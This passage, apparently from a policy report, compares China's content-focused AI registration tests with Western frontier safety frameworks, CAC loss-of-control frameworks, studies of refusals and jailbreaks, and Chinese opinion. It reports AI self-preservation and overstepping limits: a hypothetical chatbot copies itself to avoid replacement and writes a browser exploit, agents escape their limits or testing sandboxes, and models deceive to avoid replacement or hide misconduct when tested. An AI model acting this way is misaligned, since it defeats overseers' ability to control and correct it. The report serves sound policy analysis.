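- eight violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to promoting obscenity;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health;
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine or critical infrastructure, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

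The list does not include loss of control. It also does not include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, though the items on terrorism and on "other content prohibited by laws" would probably cover some requests for such help.

To test a model, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, which leaves the company some choice over the other 870. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also run an automated check on the answers to at least 1,000 questions. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks.

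For a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Testers try at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of those from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. These two rates appear in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The 5% ceiling stops a company from passing with a model that avoids Chinese politics altogether, so the model has to discuss the subject without saying anything forbidden.

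The training data must also pass checks. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or dataset is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. After filtering, inspectors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them should be clean.

A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. This suggests that the drafters had in mind harms such as insults and factual errors, which a company can correct after someone complains. The tolerance is reasonable for those harms, but a model that helped one user in a thousand start an epidemic could also pass. The Chinese standard measures how often a model does something bad, whereas people who test for catastrophic risk look for the worst thing a model can do.

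Even these requirements may be loosely enforced. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### One chatbot, two sets of checks

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a new chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. For registration, its staff sample the training data and test the chatbot's answers. They find 60 bad answers in 1,000, so the chatbot scores 94%. It refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and wrongly refuses nine of the 300 it should answer. These results are within the limits, so once the company files its algorithm, the chatbot can go on sale.

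A Western laboratory would test the same chatbot under its safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the frameworks it first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds. Testers might check whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself and keep running on its own, or automate AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections or hold the model back.

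The frameworks differ in how they treat loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. The next version added the risks that models resist shutdown or manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). xAI also covers loss of control in its framework but calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

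When the Western testers let the Hangzhou chatbot act as an agent, it found a flaw in a web browser and wrote a program to exploit it. In another trial, it copied itself to a different server after reading that engineers planned to replace it. The people who graded its answers for registration had no reason to run either test.

| What the chatbot does | Chinese registration | Western laboratory's safety framework |
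|---|---|---|
| Calls Taiwan an independent country | Tests for this | Does not test for this |
| Advises an employer to reject older applicants | Tests for this | Usually leaves this to other company policies |
| Gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen | Might catch this through a question on terrorism | Tests for this |
| Writes a working attack on a web browser | Requires no test | Tests for this |
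| Copies itself or resists shutdown | Requires no test | Tests for this at some laboratories |
| Speeds up AI research inside the company before release | Exempt | Tests for this at some laboratories |

Chinese law requires the registration, but checks for catastrophic risk are voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a later framework for open-weight models, by Concordia and the developer Z.ai.

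Western frameworks also began as promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Google DeepMind was on its third version by September 2025. Some legal duties have followed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable.

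The Hangzhou example therefore compares a state's law with private companies' policies. It shows that American developers chose to test for loss of control before any federal law required it, while the Chinese state used its power over developers mainly to control the content their products generate. It does not show that the US government regulates catastrophic risk more strictly than the Chinese government does.

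### Loss of control in the CAC's governance frameworks

The CAC has nevertheless overseen official documents that describe loss of control in some detail. The earliest is the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, published two years before Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework says that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and might then compete with humans for control.

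A revised version, Framework 2.0, appeared in September 2025. The drafters added that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it started acquiring resources and copying itself. The state newspaper China Daily quoted the passage in English. The drafters also added a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Reuters, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

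Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. A standards committee and a computer emergency centre, both under the CAC, released it with help from leading laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Impressing foreigners was probably one of the aims, since both versions of the framework came with an official English translation and the text refers to Xi's international initiative. But the CAC launched the revision during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later.

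The drafters also proposed that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and that humans retain the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. During development, engineers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. These precautions are sensible against a system that malfunctions, but less convincing against the one in the drafters' own scenario, which has copied itself and is seeking power, because switching it off on one computer does not stop a copy on another.

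Neither version of the framework is binding, so a company that ignored the passage on self-replication would face no penalty under it. Still, Chinese officials often turn such documents into standards fairly quickly. Four months after the 2024 version, the standards committee published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the 2025 version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. The standards finished by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which again concern information. If the committee issued a compulsory test for self-replication, that would show that China had begun to regulate loss of control as well as list it as a risk.

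### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

Agents are the products most likely to raise both concerns at once, because they act on their own and ordinary people already use them. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented the guidelines as part of the campaign to spread AI through the economy.

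China's guidelines for AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. Under the guidelines, users keep the final say over all of these decisions, and developers should build tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "loss of operational control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase could easily mean that a hacker has taken over the agent or that it has malfunctioned, rather than that it has goals of its own.

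Analysts disagree about how far the guidelines bind companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) thinks they have substantive implications for compliance, especially the limits on what an agent may decide. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats them as high-level preparation for later rules. The provisions on security support Trivium's reading. They let regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive industries and when to require registration, testing or recalls. For office work and entertainment, they rely mostly on companies assessing themselves. They also set no penalties, so although a bank planning to use an agent would be rash to ignore the guidelines, a regulator would need another rule to punish it for doing so.

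Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents overstated. In their view, such scenarios assume that an agent has unlimited resources and permissions, whereas humans can limit its computing power, cap its spending, restrict its access and switch it off. This argument would justify less alarm, though not indifference. But it depends on the limits working, and an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may find them in the software that confines it. OpenAI's agents got past their limits in July 2026, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a closed testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters.

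### Does "AI safety" in China mean censorship?

The China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were too quick to believe China shared their concerns. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed an AI safety pledge, which some researchers saw as a sign of agreement about catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the national standard on generative AI. The China Media Project inferred that the companies probably understood "AI safety" in the pledge much as the standard's drafters did, with political security first.

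Its best evidence is a set of sample test questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped to produce. They treat the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and public artwork as a possible form of extremism. They list efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, those from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) offered only statements about the government's work to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's chatbot suggested some, but added praise for the government's programmes.

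On the other side, Sheehan argued that the official meaning of AI safety was widening to include existential risk, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Framework 2.0, which came out after the China Media Project's article, strengthened their case. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. But they also write that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change.

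The China Media Project is right about the binding rules that companies must satisfy to do business, and its critics are right that the advisory frameworks go well beyond censorship. In judging how alarmed China's leaders are, this difference in legal force matters more than the vocabulary the documents share. The state has been willing to delay products over political content, but so far it has mostly asked experts to study loss of control. The two meanings of safety can also conflict. The China Media Project points out that some Western writers count using AI to shape public opinion for an authoritarian government as a catastrophic risk.

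### How Chinese models handle political requests

Controlled tests show whether Chinese models' answers reflect the political rules. Pan and Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in two rounds in 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. They asked each model every question 100 times.

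When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

The gap might come from already censored Chinese training data rather than from deliberate restrictions. If so, the models should do much worse in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions in general. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, came out before the 2023 measures took effect.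 This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say their study does not prove a cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request might be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

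The researchers also found that the Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise people. They refused 53.7% even of requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who tolerate some criticism but act quickly against anything that could bring people together. The pattern also matches the phrase "capacity for social mobilization" in the 2023 measures.

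American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap between Chinese models' refusal rates for China and for other countries shrank by about 42 percentage points, partly because the models often gave evasive answers instead of open refusals. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests, they could not establish that Chinese models as a group were unusually strict about politics. The difference was 18.4 percentage points, but randomly shuffling the country labels would produce one at least that large about 24% of the time, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Their strongest result is therefore about how Chinese models handle requests about China. General caution cannot explain that result,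 because the requests were otherwise identical, but the researchers do not claim to know whether it came from regulation, training data or some other part of the models' development.

Other tests also found political restrictions in Chinese models, and one found them in American models too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten commercial models. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked for political material about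 countries with strict and permissive speech laws. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as if an authoritarian country's restrictions applied to users outside it.

### How well their safeguards stop dangerous requests

Government institutes have also tested whether Chinese models will help with serious crimes. In September 2025, CAISI reported the results of testing DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

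A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open-weight model, released in June, refused most of 30 clearly criminal requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's code and mentioned no crime. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

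In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the strongest American models got considerably further on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test does not show which country's safeguards are better.

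CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its work is meant to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It had an interest in the results of its tests and chose the questions. This does not make its measurements wrong, but its method also put Chinese models at a disadvantage. For the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 tests, it downloaded the models and ran them on its own computers, without any filters that the Chinese companies add to their online services. In the GLM-5.2 tests, the American models kept their publicly available filters. Testing open-weight models this way makes sense because a criminal can also download them, and can even remove their built-in safeguards. But the results reflect the danger of releasing a model openly as well as the care its developer took. The biology test recorded how much detail a model gave but did not check whether the information was correct.

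The tests only partly support the idea that Chinese companies guard against political errors because the registration rules require it, and neglect catastrophic ones because the rules allow it. Liu and colleagues also tried to get around refusals in a separate set of requests about authoritarian politics. When they reworded the requests that Chinese models had refused in English, they obtained the forbidden help in 74.5% of cases. These safeguards failed even though Chinese companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to control political output. Weak protection against jailbreaks may therefore reflect a lack of skill, money or time, and it is poor evidence that anyone in Beijing has decided the danger is small.

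## What surveys and media studies find about Chinese opinion

In recent polls, people in China are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans and somewhat less worried about it. The polls help assess whether calm about AI is common in Chinese society and whether the public gives its leaders a reason to be cautious. However, no pollster has questioned China's leaders, and the American polls cover the general public rather than Silicon Valley, so the results cannot establish whether Xi is calmer than Amodei.

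### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report one of the few Chinese surveys to ask directly about extinction. In April 2024, they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in the country. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. The results, published that August, are already old, since the students answered three months before the Third Plenum put AI safety into a party decision and long before AI agents were a craze in China.

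Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Only 17% agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked American adults a very similar question, and 44% thought such an outcome was very or somewhat likely.

The students in the survey ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question. But when the students ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation, or second if only first choices count. The students' two rankings are compatible, because a student can think nuclear war more likely to end humanity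 than AI and still count extinction among the worst things AI might do.

Of the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would say the same about any other industry. When asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, 60.7% said no and 25.7% said yes. Fewer supported slowing down, with 35% in favor of a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed. American polls had found between 51% and 61% support for a pause, but those polls took place about a year earlier, when an open letter calling for one was still in the news.

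On one question, however, the Chinese students reported more worry than American adults. Corvino and Li used Rethink Priorities' exact wording to ask how much people worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 49% of the students reported little or no worry, compared with 72% of American adults. The apparent gap between the countries can therefore depend heavily on the question. This result does not show that China as a whole was more worried, because students at elite universities probably think about AI more than most adults do in either country.

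### The same questions in both countries

The newer polls covered the wider public and asked the same questions in both countries. Edelman (2025), a public relations firm that regularly surveys trust, asked people how they felt about "the growing use of AI", on a five-point scale from rejecting it to embracing it. In China, 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), reports a similar divide from a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

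Both questions were about people's overall view of AI, so the answers are weak evidence of how they see catastrophic risk. Someone might welcome AI because it makes work easier and still think there is a small chance it will cause a catastrophe.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked about benefits and dangers separately. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings in China and the United States.

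| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will help governments to more efficiently plan for the future and manage crises" | 5.39 | 4.45 |
| "AI will help humanity to address existential threats more successfully" | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| "AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment" | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives" | 4.20 | 5.27 |
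| "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" | 4.89 | 5.59 |

Chinese respondents were more hopeful and less worried on every item, but their average on existential threats was still well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Of the four dangers in the survey, this was the one that both Chinese and American respondents agreed with most. The Italian average, 4.85, was slightly lower than the Chinese one.

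The gap between China and the United States on that statement is 0.70 points, which is too large to be chance in samples of this size. But answers also varied within each country, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points in both, more than twice the gap between them. Many Chinese respondents must therefore have been more worried than the average American.

The gap was wider on losing control, where China had the lowest average of the nine countries by half a point. But the statement is about control over "our lives", so people might have had in mind an algorithm that decides whether they get a loan or which delivery route they take, rather than an AI system that nobody can switch off.

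The word "unchecked" causes a similar problem. The Chinese questionnaire uses 不受控制, "uncontrolled". A person who trusts the government to control AI could agree with the statement without being alarmed. Another statement, about parties using AI to manipulate voters, makes little sense in a one-party state. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether their questions on military AI worked the same way across countries, and they advise treating the national averages as approximate.

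They also found that, after accounting for other attitudes, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it. If so, a more frightened public would not necessarily ask its leaders to slow down.

### AI researchers

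Silicon Valley's warnings come mostly from people who build AI, so Chinese AI researchers would make a fairer comparison than the Chinese public. The large surveys of AI researchers include too few Chinese respondents to make that comparison.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. About 300 respondents said they worked in China, or 8% of those who named a country. The questionnaire was only in English, and the published results do not separate answers from China from the rest.

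The results still show how unusual Silicon Valley's alarm was among researchers generally. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, about 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Although a quarter of the sample worked in the United States, the respondents' typical worries were closer to those on Chen Yixin's list than to Amodei's.

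This comparison has limits. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name unemployment as the main worry, because job losses seem almost certain. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, and they answered two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Still, their answers suggest that the contrast may be between a few American companies and almost everyone else, including China.

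In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research circles also described widespread doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself. A professor from China said that people who discussed the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought it impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". But participants from Germany and Britain described similar doubts at home, and a doctoral student contrasted these doubts with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The researchers call these international comparisons speculative because they are based on few interviews.

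Expected timing may explain some of the calm. Corvino and Li cite an earlier poll by the Center for Long-term AI, which asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. Three-quarters thought it possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. A researcher who expects such systems in 25 years can take the danger seriously but feel less urgency than one who expects them in two.

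Surveys of risk specialists are even less useful for gauging Chinese opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 91 gave their region as North America and 76 as Europe. Only 17 said Asia, and some of those may not have been Chinese. Any consensus among these experts is therefore mostly a Western one.

### What Chinese readers learn of Western warnings

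Perhaps Chinese people worry less because they have not heard the argument. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, looked at how mainland media covered four Western essays. All four expect superintelligence within a few years:

- "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which calls for a huge American project to stay ahead;
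- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states might deter one another from building it;
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a scenario of a race between the United States and China;
- "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei's essay of January 2026 on the main risks of powerful AI.

The fellow found 61 Chinese articles, posts and discussions. Six were about "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 about "Situational Awareness", and more than 20 about each of the other two essays. The published account does not include the search method, so the 61 may not be typical of Chinese coverage.

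Much of this coverage was serious, even urgent. AI Era (新智元), a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay faithfully the day after it came out. A user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers still discussing dinner while the front of their car is over a cliff. Most writers were more detached, and 85% of the items took no position on the essay they described. The editors evidently thought the warnings were worth reading, but that is not evidence that they or their readers believed them.

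The coverage was much less faithful on politics. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the items mentioned it, and only 18% of those about Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of that essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these choices, since the original essays remain accessible in China and some outlets discussed the passages about China. Readers may also have been more interested in the technology than in geopolitics.

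Amodei warns in his essay about AI escaping control and about authoritarian governments using AI to keep power. The Chinese versions generally kept the warning about loss of control but softened the one about authoritarian governments. This suggests that editors consider runaway AI a safe subject, so censorship of the idea is unlikely to explain the lower worry in the polls.

Limited reach is a better explanation. Most of the items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The two most popular essays probably reached more than a million readers each, in a country of 1.4 billion. Those readers may have disproportionate influence. Research by Matt Sheehan describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into rulemaking. But the media study did not show that any of these articles reached a policymaker.

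### Cautious answers

Chinese respondents may also have hidden their doubts about a technology that the state promotes, since neither the students nor the Ipsos panel could be certain who would see their answers. The students had to use their WeChat IDs to collect their payment, and WeChat links accounts to phone numbers. Ipsos recruits its panel in advance and knows its members' basic details.

Jungherr and colleagues asked people how far they trusted certain countries to behave responsibly in the world. Chinese respondents gave China 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave the United States 4.64. The high Chinese score suggests either strong patriotism or caution about criticizing the country in a survey. If some respondents overstated their trust in China, they may have overstated their enthusiasm for AI too.

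Caution probably inflates support for AI and for government regulation, but it would not push every answer in the same direction. Official texts had also warned about AI's risks by 2026, so a respondent who wanted to sound loyal could safely agree that uncontrolled AI threatened humanity. Chinese respondents did not avoid rating that statement, as 945 of the 1,000 did so, compared with 894 Americans. The students' greatest concern in 2024 was surveillance, an awkward answer in a country whose government watches its citizens closely. They were not asked whose surveillance they feared, but many seem to have answered frankly.

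Censorship can also affect sincere answers, because people form opinions from what they can read. Wang reports that the authorities removed articles warning that China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and others arguing that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a proposed national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People who seldom see such criticism will probably think better of AI in general. The effect on their fear of extinction is harder to guess, because the censors in these cases were protecting government policy and national pride.

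### Worry without organised resistance

Even accurate polls would be a poor guide to the pressure on China's leaders, because people need organisations to turn their opinions into pressure. In the United States, as Wang points out, digital rights groups campaign against surveillance, labour groups press companies over lost jobs, and environmental activists fight data centres. Parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. In China, Xi's government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, so the people most affected by AI have few ways to act together.

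Wang's argument is compatible with some criticism being allowed. Chinese people complain online about AI scams and lost jobs, and a court recently ruled that a company could not fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. Regulators have also restricted chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. But the state decides which complaints to act on, and a minister can ignore the others without facing a lawsuit or an election.

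Outsiders therefore can't infer much from the quiet about whether the leadership is alarmed. Leaders would face no organised demand to slow down or opposition to going faster, whether they feared losing control of AI or dismissed the danger. In 2024, students who supported a pause made up more than a third of the sample. An American who agreed with them could join a campaign or work for a sympathetic candidate, but the students would mostly have to hope that someone in the leadership already shared their view.

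## Scientists and company leaders, and their access to the leadership

A few Chinese scientists are much better placed than those students to influence the leadership. They run state-backed laboratories, advise ministries and appear in party newspapers, and several have publicly warned that people could lose control of AI. Company leaders talk less about danger, and one of the best known says openly that he is trying to build AI that trains itself.

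### Five scientists on loss of control

Zeng Yi speaks the most plainly about extinction. He is a professor at Renmin University and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also co-chairs an AI committee of the World Internet Conference, whose members met more than 50 experts in March 2026 to plan a report on frontier AI risk (World Internet Conference, 2026).

On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* printed a dialogue between Zeng and one of its commentators, Peng Fei. They discussed an international statement, open for signature since October 2025, that called for a pause on superintelligence. Peng said that people had learned to manage earlier technological revolutions and asked why this one should be different. Zeng replied that superintelligence might think for itself and surpass human intelligence, which no earlier tool had done. He named failed alignment and loss of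 control as the core risks, because even a small mismatch between a very capable system's goals and human values could become catastrophic. He cited research in which language models deceived people to avoid replacement and hid misconduct when they detected a test.

Companies' usual remedy is to train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but Zeng thought this would probably fail with superintelligence. He hoped such a system might develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, but he did not explain how. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he concluded that developers should "slow down a bit" and make the technology safe first, rather than chase quick success. Amodei made a similar request eight months later.

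On 4 July, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. His reason, quoted by the Chinese news site Guancha, was that nobody had yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that no one could ever build an AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety, so people should never let AI decide for them. In his account, people can lose control by handing it to AI, starting with the agents they already use.

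Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, co-wrote a paper in October 2023 with Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. They wrote that unchecked AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and, as Sheehan reports, asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In July 2025 Xue and Yao signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by Chinese and foreign experts. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the signatories warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and that some existing systems already undermine their makers' safety efforts. These joint statements don't show how likely Xue himself thinks a disaster is.

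Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of Chinese experts' statements, traces his interest to 2015, when he hoped that humanity might merge into a machine "superbrain" but did not know whether people would meet angels or devils. He co-wrote the 2021 paper about an intelligence explosion with Wen Gao and others, and in 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear. His academy has produced little safety research.

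The Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, has produced far more. Zhou proposes a "45-degree law", under which each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Safety and capability have no common unit, so a developer cannot use the law alone to decide when to stop. The thresholds in the laboratory's voluntary framework are more usable. The laboratory's researchers tested 18 leading models against them for behaviours including deception, self-replication and collusion between models.

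Zhang Bo, who helped to start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, uses "loss of control" more loosely. He said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, meaning that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. But he thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot obey completely, so he recommends thorough testing and supervision throughout development and use. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

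These men disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. Zeng would slow down, Huang would strengthen defences, Zhou would make safety research keep pace, and Zhang would test and regulate. Some of them expect the danger later than Silicon Valley does. In 2024 Huang expected AI to do everything humans can in about 20 years, and Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, wrote that some colleagues at Anthropic feared everyone could die by 2030.

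### What company leaders say

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is alarmed about frontier AI but is also speeding up its development. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, which the financial site Wall Street News reprinted, he announced a two-year push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the combined intelligence of all humanity. The plan includes "fully self-training" AI, in which models would produce their own training data, compete against one another and rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that progress no longer depended on the speed of human engineers. Tang called the move towards superintelligence irreversible.

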